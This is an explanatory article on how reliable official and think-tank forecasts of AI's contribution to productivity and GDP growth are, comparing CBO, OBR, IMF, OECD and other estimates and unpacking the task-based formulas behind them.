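# How reliable are official forecasts that AI will raise national productivity and growth?

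## What is an official growth forecast, and what would make one reliable?

An official growth forecast is a public body's projection of how fast an economy will grow. Finance ministries, budget offices, central banks and international institutions all publish them. They usually forecast real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, adjusted for price changes. Governments need these forecasts because growth affects their budgets. When output grows faster, incomes and income-tax receipts also grow faster, and spending on unemployment benefits tends to fall.

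Most of the examples here come from two budget offices. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the ten-year economic projections behind the US Congress's budget figures. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent body, does the same job for the United Kingdom over five years. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that real GDP will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October budget, forecasts average UK growth of around 1½ percent a year. Artificial intelligence is one of many factors in these forecasts. CBO expects the spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code) to add about 0.1 percentage points (pp) a year to growth, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026).

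Both offices publish a single central path. In its January outlook, CBO (2026) describes projections that fall "in the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law". The OBR is more precise. In *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts*, it says that it does not, and that, other things equal, the outcome is as likely to be above the forecast as below it, with a 50 percent chance of each. The OBR has to judge whether the government is more likely than not to meet its fiscal targets, and a cautious forecast would bias that judgement.

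A forecast that is equally likely to prove too high or too low is a median, and unlikely extremes barely affect a median. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90 percent chance that AI adds 0.1 percentage points (pp) a year to growth and a 10 percent chance that it adds 3 pp. The median is 0.1 pp, while the probability-weighted average is about 0.4 pp. A budget office that publishes 0.1 pp has fulfilled its remit, even though it takes the large effect seriously.

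CBO makes its projections "under current law," which means it assumes that Congress will make no changes beyond those already written into statute. *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz 2025) gives the example of a tax deduction of up to $40,000 that drops to $10,000 after 2029. CBO builds in the drop, whatever anyone expects Congress to do. Private forecasters put some probability on an extension, so CBO has had to adjust its figures before comparing them with other forecasts. Keith Hall, a former CBO director, wrote that the agency's baseline is not intended as a forecast of what will happen. It gives legislators a neutral benchmark for measuring their choices. If Congress then changes the law and growth departs from the projection, some of the error is due to the change in law.

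### What growth is made of

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because people work with better methods, but also because they have more machines and software to work with, or because the workforce has become more skilled. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth left over after accounting for the growth of capital and labour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sets out the arithmetic in its handbook page, BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology*, following a 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow:

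output growth = TFP growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)

The shares are the fractions of the income from production that go to the owners of capital and to workers, and they sum to one. The method assumes that markets are competitive enough for each input to earn what it contributes, and that doubling all inputs doubles output.

Real numbers for 2025 come from BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), which covers the US private nonfarm business sector. Output grew by 2.6 percent, capital by 2.7 percent and labour input by 1.1 percent. The published totals imply a capital share of roughly 0.38, so the line reads:

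2.6 ≈ 0.8 + (0.38 × 2.7) + (0.62 × 1.1)

The right-hand side adds up to 2.5, and the difference is due to rounding. Hours rose by only 0.4 percent, and the rest of the growth in labour input came from a shift towards more educated and experienced workers. Output per hour therefore rose by 2.2 percent. TFP contributed 0.8 pp of that, additional capital per hour 0.9 pp and the changed make-up of the workforce 0.4 pp, again with a small difference due to rounding.

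AI can enter this sum as capital, when a company buys servers and software, or as TFP, when a company gets more out of the people and equipment it already has. So an estimate that AI will add half a point to TFP growth is a different and usually larger claim than an estimate that it will add half a point to labour productivity growth, since the labour productivity figure may include the contribution of new equipment.

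Beyond a few years, forecasters stop trying to predict booms and recessions and rely on potential output, the output an economy can sustain without rising inflation. CBO builds it from projections of the labour force, the services that the capital stock provides, and TFP. Betz explains that, as of 2025, the agency based long-run TFP growth on a weighted average of the past 25 years, then added the effects of anything that departs strongly from that experience. That average already includes the effects of smartphones, cloud computing and much of the internet's spread through business. A forecaster who starts from it should therefore add only the amount by which AI's contribution will exceed that of earlier technologies, which may be a good deal less than AI's total contribution.

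The rates in question look tiny, and over a decade they are not. Take CBO's 1.8 percent a year as the starting path and add three different amounts to it:

| Extra growth a year | Output after ten years (start = 100) | Gain over the starting path |
|---|---|---|
| none | 119.5 | – |
| 0.1 pp | 120.7 | about 1 percent |
| 0.8 pp | 129.3 | about 8 percent |
| 1.5 pp | 138.4 | about 16 percent |

The US economy produces about $32 trillion a year, so even the smallest of these gains is worth about $320 billion annually. Public debate often confuses the two ways of stating them. "AI will raise GDP by 8 percent within ten years" and "AI will raise growth by 0.8 percentage points a year for ten years" describe about the same gain. "AI will raise growth by 8 percent" describes a much smaller one, in which annual growth rises from 1.8 percent to 1.9 percent.

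### Baselines, scenarios and potential estimates

Three kinds of figures are called forecasts. One is the baseline forecast, the single central path on which a government builds its budget. CBO's 1.8 percent is an example.

A scenario is a path that the forecaster works out from stated assumptions, usually without attaching a probability. For instance, the OBR calculates that annual government borrowing could be £50 billion lower if productivity growth ran 0.5 percentage points above its forecast, or £40 billion higher if it ran 0.5 points below, but it does not say how likely either case is. The OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* uses the same approach. Its upside case assumes that productivity grows by 1.2 percent a year from 2025 to 2029, 0.3 points faster than the central forecast at the time, to show how that would affect the public finances.

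A potential estimate gives the amount AI could add if adoption and other conditions are met. An invented but typical example is a report finding that AI could raise national output by 8 percent by 2036 if every firm used it well. The estimate depends mostly on that condition. In September 2026 only 30 percent of British businesses reported using any type of AI, up from 15 percent two years earlier, according to official survey data cited by the OBR. If a minister or headline writer leaves out the condition, readers can't tell the potential estimate from a baseline forecast.

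Only a baseline can be scored directly against what happened. If growth falls short of a potential estimate, its publisher can correctly answer that firms did not adopt the technology as the estimate required. A scenario can be tested fairly only when its assumptions come true, and the test is then of the reasoning that led from those assumptions to the result. Evaluators sometimes have good reason to score a scenario anyway. OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) judges the office's five-year-ahead performance by the central scenario of July 2020, because the official forecast of March 2020 came just before the first pandemic lockdown and offered little to learn from.

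### Bias, accuracy and calibration

Forecasters can be judged on bias, accuracy and calibration, and they can do well on one measure but badly on another. Forecasts are biased if they are too high or too low on average. Accuracy depends on the size of the errors, whatever their direction. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen.

A forecaster can be unbiased and still badly overconfident. Suppose one predicts growth of 2 percent every year for six years, each time claiming to be 90 percent sure that growth will be between 1.5 and 2.5 percent. Growth turns out to be 0.5, 3.5, 1.0, 3.0, 1.8 and 2.2 percent. The average is exactly 2 percent, so the forecasts have no bias. But only two of the six outcomes fall inside the range, which is 33 percent rather than the claimed 90, and the typical miss is about 1 percentage point.

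Professional economic forecasters tend to be overconfident. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks them for probabilities as well as point forecasts. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that researchers who examined 16,559 forecasts made since 1968 found the respondents 53 percent confident on average and correct 23 percent of the time. When forecasters said they were certain, they were right about two times in three. An abstract of the same research, *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), adds that there was little sign of an optimistic bias. Overconfidence also grows as forecasts look further ahead. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, found that the forecasters' stated uncertainty matches the size of their errors up to a year ahead,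 but not beyond that. The finding is based on survey rounds from 1982 to 2022, according to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). Nearly all claims about AI and growth concern periods longer than a year.

Budget offices guard against some of this by basing their ranges on their own past errors. CBO measures bias by the average error and accuracy by the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error). For its five-year forecasts of output growth made between 1979 and 2018, CBO (2023) reports that the average forecast was 0.2 pp too high and the root mean square error was 1.1 pp. Based on these errors, it estimated in 2023 that growth over the next five years had roughly a two-thirds chance of averaging between 0.6 and 3.1 percent, with a central estimate of 1.9 percent. An AI effect of 0.1 pp a year is less than a tenth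 of the typical error, so nobody could tell from CBO's record on GDP whether its AI estimate was wrong by that much in either direction.

The OBR gives a one-in-five chance that UK growth in 2027 exceeds 2¼ percent and a similar chance that the economy shrinks. It notes that its method for estimating these chances assumes past errors are representative of future ones and ignores how uncertain the present is. If AI were to change growth more than anything has in recent decades, forecast ranges built this way would be too narrow.

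Checking calibration also requires many forecasts. CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that US growth in 2026 will be between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. Growth of 4.2 percent would not refute that estimate, since it leaves a one-in-three chance of growth outside the range. Five-year forecasts are harder to check because the period from 1979 to 2022 contains only eight complete, non-overlapping five-year periods.

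### Outcomes that move, and one that nobody observes

A forecast's measured accuracy can change because statisticians keep revising the figures used to judge it. Under Britain's long-standing method of counting hours, output per hour grew by 0.4 percent a year between 2010 and 2024. In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics published estimates using a new method, which mainly allows for more annual leave, and the figure rose to 1.0 percent. The office scheduled the new series to become the official measure in November. A forecast of 1 percent a year would look far too optimistic against the old figures but accurate against the new ones. The OBR observes that its past forecasts now look less over-optimistic in some years. Growth in output per worker hardly changed, so whether a forecast failed can also depend on whether productivity is measured per hour or per worker.

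Estimates of American TFP growth are also revised. BLS first estimated that private business TFP grew 1.3 percent in 2024, then raised the figure to 1.5 percent nine months later and to 1.6 percent in its March 2026 release. The first revision was twice the yearly effect that CBO expects from AI.

The effect of a single technology such as AI is harder to forecast than GDP itself. It is the difference between how the economy performs with AI and how it would perform without it, and only one of those paths ever happens. Forecasters can model the other, which economists call the counterfactual. CBO did so for the recent surge in immigration, as Betz describes, by modelling an economy in which net immigration stayed near its level before 2020. The resulting estimate is only as good as the model, and immigration is easier to model than AI because governments count the people who arrive. TFP does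 not isolate AI's contribution. According to BLS, it captures the joint influence of technology, efficiency, scale, the movement of resources between firms, and other factors.

We can't tell from total growth alone whether a forecast was right about AI. Suppose CBO projects growth of 1.8 percent, including 0.1 percentage points from AI, and actual growth is 2.3 percent. AI may have added 0.6 points, or it may have added nothing while more people worked longer hours. Even if growth were exactly 1.8 percent, AI could have added 0.5 points while an energy shock subtracted 0.4.

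Growth forecasts tied to tax policy are also hard to judge by comparing them with actual growth. The Council of Economic Advisers, the White House's own economists, projected growth of roughly 4 percent a year from 2025 through 2028. Actual growth was about 2.5 percent in fiscal year 2025 and 2.2 percent in 2026, according to the *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* (2026) from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a fiscal watchdog. The GDP forecast has been well off so far, but the committee cautions that the gap does not by itself show that the White House misjudged the effects of its tax law, because many changes unrelated to that law or to tariffs can also affect growth.

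One way to help estimate how productivity would have grown without AI is to compare industries, because AI should first lift the firms that make and use it. The OBR tried this with British data, but the results don't clearly show an AI effect. Output per worker in information and communication grew at an annual rate of 7.6 percent between late 2024 and mid-2026, up from 1.3 percent in 2022–24. That is consistent with an AI effect, but the same industry had grown 5.6 percent a year before the pandemic. Productivity also sped up in hotels and restaurants, where AI has so far played little part, from a fall of 3.3 percent a year to a rise of 3.2 percent.

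## How much growth from AI do governments, official institutions and think tanks now project?

The American and British budget offices expect AI to add little to growth over the next few years. America's CBO allows for about 0.1 percentage points a year, and Britain's OBR for 0.2 points by 2030. Governments that want to promote AI quote much larger figures. The British government, whose budget is based on the OBR's forecast, has publicised an estimate of up to 1.5 points a year.

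### CBO's tenth of a point

CBO adds its 0.1 percentage points to annual TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government, households and non-profit organisations and produces about three quarters of US GDP. After ten years, the sector's TFP would be about 1 percent higher than without AI. The direct effect on GDP would be slightly smaller because the sector is only part of the economy. But higher TFP also makes new equipment more profitable, and the extra investment could make up the difference.

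Even with this allowance, CBO (2026) does not forecast fast growth. In the summary of its February outlook, it expects productivity to grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI, but it also expects an ageing population to keep the labour supply growing slowly. Its growth projections for the years after 2026 are about the same as those it made in January 2025. AEI also cites lower immigration as a reason growth averages only 1.8 percent. For 2027 and 2028, CBO (2026) lists AI as one of several supports for growth, along with the extra workers and investment it expects from the 2025 tax and spending law.

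CBO based these projections on economic developments up to 3 December 2025, so its allowance for AI reflects evidence that is now a year old. Columbia Gorge News quotes Douglas Elmendorf, who ran the agency from 2009 to 2015, as saying that in a forecast of his own he "would put in a bigger boost from artificial intelligence", though he did not think anybody could know.

### Britain's allowance, now and in the long run

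The OBR's central estimate, explained in November 2025, was that AI would add 0.2 pp to productivity growth in the final year of its five-year forecast, after building up as more firms adopted the technology. CBO's 0.1 pp is an average over ten years, so the two forecasts are much closer than they look. If the British effect grew in a straight line from zero, it would raise the level of productivity by about 0.6 percent over five years, compared with 0.5 percent at CBO's rate.

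The OBR expected TFP growth to recover from 0.3 percent in 2026 to 0.8 percent in 2030 for three reasons: AI, planning reforms, and the fading of past shocks such as the pandemic and the energy crisis. It judged that AI would raise productivity less over those five years than information and communications technology did before 2008. Even with AI included, the OBR lowered its forecast for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 percent.

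In October 2026 the OBR kept its judgement that TFP growth will reach 0.8 percent in 2030, so its allowance for AI has presumably not changed. It now expects labour productivity to grow by 1.1 percent in 2031. The main change since March was stronger business investment, which gives each worker more capital. The October outlook lists AI as a possible reason for growth to beat the forecast, and the OBR will keep monitoring the evidence before deciding how to reflect AI in its forecasts.

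Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports a much larger OBR estimate, that AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 0.8 percentage points within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of the decade. The OBR called the impact highly uncertain and has not built this estimate into its long-term projections.

Those projections appear in the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (July 2026), which looks 50 years ahead. In its baseline, TFP growth rises from 0.8 percent at the end of the medium-term forecast to 1 percent ten years later. The OBR attributes the rise to AI's growing effect and the fading damage from Brexit. If AI accounted for the whole rise, it would add 0.2 pp to the 0.2 pp already in the forecast for 2030, bringing its contribution to 0.4 pp by about 2040, half the figure Bloomberg reported.

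The OBR projects long-run labour productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year, the same rate as in its 2024 projections, despite two more years of AI development. It now expects growth to take longer to reach that rate, and its projected average over the 50 years is slightly lower than before.

The OBR is open about the range of outside opinion. It cites optimistic estimates that AI could add up to 0.8 pp a year to productivity growth and cautious ones of under 0.2 pp. But it does not use those estimates to set its own alternative scenarios. It takes them from British history:

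- In the higher productivity scenario, TFP grows by about 1.3 percent a year, as it did in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis. That is 0.3 pp above the baseline.
- In the lower one, TFP grows by 0.2 percent a year, as it has since 2009. That is 0.8 pp below the baseline.

By 2075–76, GDP is almost 17 percent above the baseline in the better case and around 35 percent below it in the worse one, so the downside is more than twice as large as the upside. The OBR considered a stronger scenario based on the 1946–1974 boom but did not model it, because that period had special advantages, including postwar recovery and plenty of room to catch up with existing technology.

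### Where the £47 billion comes from

The British government launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to build computing capacity and spread the use of AI, on 13 January 2025. Its press release, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI*, credited the International Monetary Fund (IMF) with an estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. The government said such gains could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade.

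The IMF's estimate applied "if AI is fully embraced", and the £47 billion depended on the country realising the gains in full. Twenty months after the launch, most British businesses still reported using no AI.

The £47 billion figure is also easy to misread. It is 1.5 percent of British GDP, which is about £3.1 trillion a year, so it seems to be the amount AI would add each year on top of its gains from earlier years. On that reading, by the tenth year the economy would produce about £470 billion a year more than it would have without AI. If £47 billion were the whole annual gain, AI would raise GDP by 1.5 percent only once, which is a single year of the effect the IMF described.

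A boost of 1.5 pp is larger than the total productivity growth that the OBR expects in any year of its forecast. The IMF does not forecast a boost that large either. When the OBR compared forecasts in November 2025, the IMF was among a cluster close to the OBR's 1.0 percent for British productivity growth from all causes. An institution can publish a large estimate of AI's potential and a low forecast without contradicting itself, because only the forecast has to allow for firms that adopt AI slowly or use it badly. A minister who cites the IMF for the 1.5 pp is therefore citing an estimate of potential that the IMF leaves out of its central forecast.

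### How "could" turns into "will"

The press release kept the words "up to" and "if". People often drop such words when they shorten an estimate for a headline or a speech. For example, *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Methodology*, by the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), presents three scenarios in which AI adds between 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, worth between £400 billion and £1 trillion over ten years. The title gives only the top of that range. The word "Opportunity" still suggests that the gain is conditional, but a speaker who says that AI is worth £1 trillion to Britain leaves out the two lower scenarios, the word "could" and the ten-year period.

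BCG calls its estimates conservative because they assume no improvement in AI beyond its current capabilities and are lower than comparable scenarios from the OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries. That is fair compared with other estimates of AI's potential, but even BCG's lowest scenario is higher than the 0.2 percentage points that the OBR expects by 2030 in the forecast behind the British budget.

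The pound figures are also hard to compare directly, because BCG's £1 trillion is the sum of ten years of gains, while the government's £47 billion is an average yearly addition. If AI added £47 billion in the first year, £94 billion in the second and so on, the gains over ten years would total about £2.6 trillion. The government's claim is more optimistic than BCG's because it assumes AI will add 1.5 pp to growth rather than 0.8 pp.

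### Estimates from other institutions

In the OECD paper *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in countries such as the United States and Britain. Those countries have large finance and IT industries, where AI can do more of the work, and their firms are adopting it faster. The estimated gains in several other G7 countries were up to 50% smaller. These estimates are scenarios, and they vary largely because of different assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and how capable it becomes.

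The IMF's January 2026 *World Economic Outlook Update* estimated that AI could add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth in the medium term, depending on how fast it spreads and how well countries prepare. The IMF's central forecast is much more modest. The OBR, which uses IMF projections for the world economy, reports that global growth slows from 3.4 percent in 2025 to 3.0 percent in 2026 and then averages around 3 percent. AI does affect that forecast. In July the IMF noted that the growth and adoption of AI had given the technology sector momentum, which partly offset the damage from higher energy prices. Much of such an effect can come from spending on data centres and chips, which can raise GDP before AI makes any office or factory more productive.

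Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the federal government, came closer to making a forecast. In its August 2025 interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, it judged that AI would probably raise TFP by more than 2.3 percent over the next decade, but stressed how uncertain this was. It estimated that this would raise labour productivity by about 4.3 percent. These gains equal roughly 0.2 pp of TFP growth and 0.4 pp of labour productivity growth a year. The labour productivity gain is larger because it also includes the effect of new equipment that businesses would install.

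The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania that analyses US fiscal policy, is about as cautious as the budget offices. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), it projected that AI would raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and by 3.7 percent by 2075. The effect on annual growth peaks at 0.2 pp in 2032, then fades to less than 0.04 pp as industries finish adopting the technology and only a slight shift towards faster-growing sectors remains. The OBR instead expects AI's contribution to keep growing after 2030, so forecasts that match for the early 2030s can still differ in later decades.

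NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, is far more ambitious. In *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), it estimated that faster adoption of AI across industries could add $500 billion to $600 billion to India's GDP by 2035. The economy would otherwise reach about $6.6 trillion, so AI would make it around 8 or 9 percent larger, adding 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points to annual growth. The report was written to show how India could reach the government's goal of 8 percent annual growth, with AI providing about a third of the extra output needed.

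### The figures side by side

The table converts each estimate into percentage points a year. Where a source gives only a total gain, the figure is the annual average over the period.

| Body | Date | What AI raises | Horizon | Effect (pp a year) | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, as reported by AEI | Feb 2026 | US nonfarm business TFP | 2026–36 | 0.1 | Baseline forecast |
| OBR | Nov 2025 | UK productivity | Final year of a five-year forecast | 0.2 | Baseline forecast |
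| OBR | July 2026 | UK TFP | Ten years from 2030–31 | Up to 0.2 more, shared with fading Brexit effects | Long-term baseline scenario |
| OBR, as reported by Bloomberg | Nov 2025 | UK productivity | Within ten years | Up to 0.8 | Potential estimate |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Sept 2025 | US productivity and GDP | To 2035 | About 0.15 | Central projection |
| Productivity Commission | Aug 2025 | Australian TFP | Ten years | Over 0.2 | Estimate judged likely |
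| Productivity Commission | Aug 2025 | Australian labour productivity | Ten years | About 0.4 | Estimate judged likely |
| OECD | June 2025 | US and UK labour productivity | Ten years | 0.4 to 1.3 | Scenarios |
| IMF | Jan 2026 | World GDP | Medium term | 0.1 to 0.8 | Potential estimate |
| BCG | Undated | UK labour productivity | Ten years | 0.3 to 0.8 | Scenarios |
| NITI Aayog | Sept 2025 | Indian GDP | To 2035 | 0.8 to 0.9 | Potential estimate |
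| UK government, citing the IMF | Jan 2025 | UK productivity | Ten years | Up to 1.5 | Potential estimate |

Most of the bodies that had to give a central estimate chose one between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points. The estimates from CBO, the OBR and the Penn Wharton Budget Model all fall in that range, and the Productivity Commission's estimate for TFP is only slightly above it. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they relied on the same few studies.

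The Australian and CBO estimates are lower than the OECD's partly because they are stated as TFP growth rather than labour productivity growth. Converted to labour productivity, the Australian estimate matches the bottom of the OECD's range. The conversion makes less difference in the OBR's long-term model, where adding 0.3 pp to TFP growth raises labour productivity growth by about 0.4 pp. At that ratio, CBO's 0.1 pp would still be less than 0.2 pp of labour productivity growth, well short of the 0.4 pp at the bottom of the OECD's range. The rest of the gap reflects different assumptions about adoption and about what AI can do.

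How cautious official bodies are depends on what the figure is for. The OBR put 0.2 pp in the forecast used to test the government's fiscal targets and published 0.8 pp as a possibility. The British government used the IMF's upper estimate to launch a policy. Estimates of what AI could add can be less cautious because nobody has to raise taxes if they turn out to be wrong.

### The White House's 3 percent

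The US administration expects growth of 3.0 percent a year, according to AEI, far above CBO's 1.8 percent. *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters*, a comparison by the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, lists growth forecasts for 2026 of 2.2 percent from CBO, 2.3 percent from the Federal Reserve and 3.2 percent from the White House budget office. Despite the title, CBO's forecast is close to the Federal Reserve's.

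After ten years of 3.0 percent growth, the US economy would be about 12 percent larger than after ten years of 1.8 percent growth, a difference of nearly $5 trillion in annual output at today's prices.

Some of the gap between the White House and CBO forecasts arises because the White House assumes that Congress will adopt the president's policies, while CBO assumes current law. AI is unlikely to be the main source of the administration's 3 percent figure. The first Trump administration's budget of May 2017, published before generative AI had any commercial importance, also projected that growth would reach 3 percent and stay there. More recently, the Council of Economic Advisers tied its high growth projections to the 2025 tax law.

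AI could still make the forecast come true, even if the forecast was not based on it. CBO already includes about 0.1 pp from AI, so AI would have to add around 1.3 pp a year in total to close the gap on its own. Of the estimates in the table, only the top of the OECD's range and the figure quoted by the British government are that high. Both depend on wide adoption, and both are for productivity, so GDP growth would rise by the same amount only if people worked as many hours as before.

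Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that 3 percent growth would help steady the federal debt. Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, reports that CBO's director thinks growth would have to reach 5 to 6 percent if the government relied on it alone, which he considers "probably not plausible". Raising growth from 1.8 to 5 percent would take another 3.2 pp a year, more than twice the largest AI effect in the table.

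## How are the AI growth figures calculated, and why do they differ so much?

Economists get many of these projections by multiplying a few estimates: how much of the economy's work AI can help with, how much of that work firms will do with AI, and how much they will save on it. They have used nearly the same formula to project ten-year productivity gains ranging from 0.7 to 20 percent. Most of the gap comes from differences in their estimates.

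### From tasks to the whole economy

The method treats the economy as a list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or answering a customer's complaint. AI makes some of these tasks cheaper. Economists convert the savings into a figure for national productivity using Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, TFP rises by roughly the percentage cost saving on a task multiplied by the task's share of GDP. If a task accounts for 10 percent of GDP and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper, TFP rises by about 2 percent, because people and equipment worth 2 percent of GDP can do something else.

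The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the gain from the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average saving on each. In practice this means multiplying four numbers:

TFP gain over ten years = GDP share of exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth doing with AI × saving on labour costs × labour share

The inputs come from different places:

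- Exposed tasks make up 19.9 percent of GDP. Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could significantly cut the time they take.
- About 23 percent of those tasks are worth doing with AI. Svanberg and colleagues estimated this share for computer vision, which is software that interprets images.
- AI saves about 27 percent of labour costs. This is the average from two experiments, in which productivity rose by 14 percent among customer-service staff and by 40 percent in professional writing.
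- Labour accounts for 0.57 of the cost of the exposed tasks. The rest goes on things like equipment and buildings, which the formula assumes AI does not make cheaper.

The calculation is then:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

That is 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The estimate is small mainly because the first two numbers together imply that AI will affect only 4.6 percent of the economy's work by the end of the decade.

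Acemoglu's figure has changed slightly. The April 2024 draft put the gain at no more than 0.71 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on an economics blog. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists 0.66 percent, with a labour share of 53.5 percent. Acemoglu thinks even these figures may be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and assess, and he expects smaller savings on work that depends on context and has no clear measure of success.

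CBO's allowance for AI is about the same size, equivalent to a TFP gain of about 0.75 percent across the whole economy over ten years.

### Ten times the gain from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula and got 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 pp a year. They kept the labour share and changed the other three inputs. The table changes them one at a time:

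| Inputs | Exposed | Worth doing with AI | Saving | Labour share | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.57 | 0.7% |
| With higher exposure | 60% | 23% | 27% | 0.57 | 2.1% |
| And more tasks worth doing with AI | 60% | 50% | 27% | 0.57 | 4.6% |
| And a larger saving | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 | 6.8% |

Exposure makes the biggest difference, and different ways of measuring it give very different results. Studies that rate individual tasks find that AI could help with just under 20 percent of them in rich countries. Pizzinelli and colleagues, economists at the IMF, looked instead at the human abilities that work requires and got around 60 percent for the United States and 68 percent for Britain. Aghion and Bunel chose the 60 percent figure. It is a share of tasks rather than of GDP, so they had to assume the two shares are similar.

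Their change to the 23 percent is easier to defend. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that share at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes AI will get no cheaper. The same study has scenarios with falling costs. If costs fall by 22 percent a year, which is how fast computing had been getting cheaper, about half of the tasks become worth doing with AI within ten years. If costs halve every year, the share rises to about 80 percent. All these figures are for computer vision, though, and it isn't clear how well they apply to systems that write text or code.

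The larger saving comes from an experiment with programmers that found a 55.8 percent gain. Acemoglu left it out because the task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it and also used a later result for customer-service staff, whose gain grew from 14 to about 25 percent after a few months with the software.

Because the inputs are multiplied together, moderate disagreements about each one produce a large disagreement about the result. Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 percentage points a year with the lowest plausible value for every input, and 1.24 with the highest. The inputs could all turn out high together, because a more capable AI system can do more tasks and probably also saves more time on each. A forecaster who is too low on one input may therefore well be too low on the others.

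The two forecasts also share much of their evidence. Both use the experiments with customer-service staff and writers, and both rely on the same study of computer vision. If they agree, that is weaker support than agreement between two independent forecasts would be.

### The 20 percent estimate

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) put much larger gains into the formula. Merali, an economist at Yale, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that took about 26 minutes each. Some worked alone, and the rest had help from one of 13 language models. Those with AI earned 81.3 percent more per minute before bonuses. Base pay per task was fixed, so this measures how much faster they worked.

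Newer models helped more. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8 percent. Merali assumed that this would continue and calculated the gain five years ahead, as an average for the decade:

1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ − 1 ≈ 1.751, or 175.1 percent

He then multiplied it by Acemoglu's figures for exposure and the labour share:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199, or about 20 percent

Merali assumes that using AI is profitable on every exposed task, rather than on Acemoglu's 23 percent of them, because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. With the 23 percent figure, Merali's result drops to 4.6 percent over ten years.

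The calculation also uses a productivity gain where the formula requires a cost saving, which can never exceed 100 percent. Someone who becomes 175 percent more productive finishes a task in 36 percent of the time, so the saving is 64 percent. Using 64 percent instead of 175 percent cuts the estimate by almost two thirds. The difference hardly matters for small gains, since a 14 percent productivity gain is a 12 percent saving.

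| Version of the calculation | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| As published | 19.9% |
| With 50 percent of exposed tasks worth doing with AI | 9.9% |
| With 23 percent of exposed tasks worth doing with AI | 4.6% |
| With a 64 percent cost saving, on all exposed tasks | 7.2% |
| With a 64 percent cost saving, on 23 percent of exposed tasks | 1.7% |

The 7.2 percent is probably a little low, because customers buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. Some economists measure large changes in logarithms, which gives a saving of 11.5 percent.

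Merali has a point about costs, since a chatbot is cheap and a share calculated for computer-vision systems may be a poor guide to it. But the 20 percent figure depends on firms using AI for all the work it can help with, and firms can be slow to adopt a tool that would save them money. The figure also applies the average speed-up to all of that work, although AI helped much less in the experiment with tasks that involved several steps and outside tools. The gain on those tasks was too small to distinguish from zero.

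Some of Merali's other choices make the estimate too low. Merali keeps exposure at 19.9 percent for ten years, even as the models improve. The gain after ten years should depend on how good AI is at the end of the decade, when the same trend would give a productivity gain of over 300 percent. The participants also used plain chatbots with little access to tools. On analytical tasks, the best models scored above 6 out of 7 when working alone, but people using them scored only about 4.3, no better than people using weaker models. A firm that gave the whole task to the model might have gained more.

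### Adoption curves

Forecasters can estimate how quickly firms will start using AI, rather than which tasks will be profitable. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the institute of the AI company Anthropic, does this for the United States up to 2030. It uses an S-shaped curve, on which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off near its maximum.

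Surveys found that 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, but most of them used it for few tasks and only some of the time. So Korinek and colleagues start by assuming that in mid-2026 firms used AI 10 percent of the time on tasks it could help with. In their three scenarios, this share rises to 20, 40 or 60 percent by the start of 2030, and would reach half by 2036, late 2030 or mid-2029, respectively. All three scenarios fit the same survey data, so the result depends on the value the forecaster picks for 2030.

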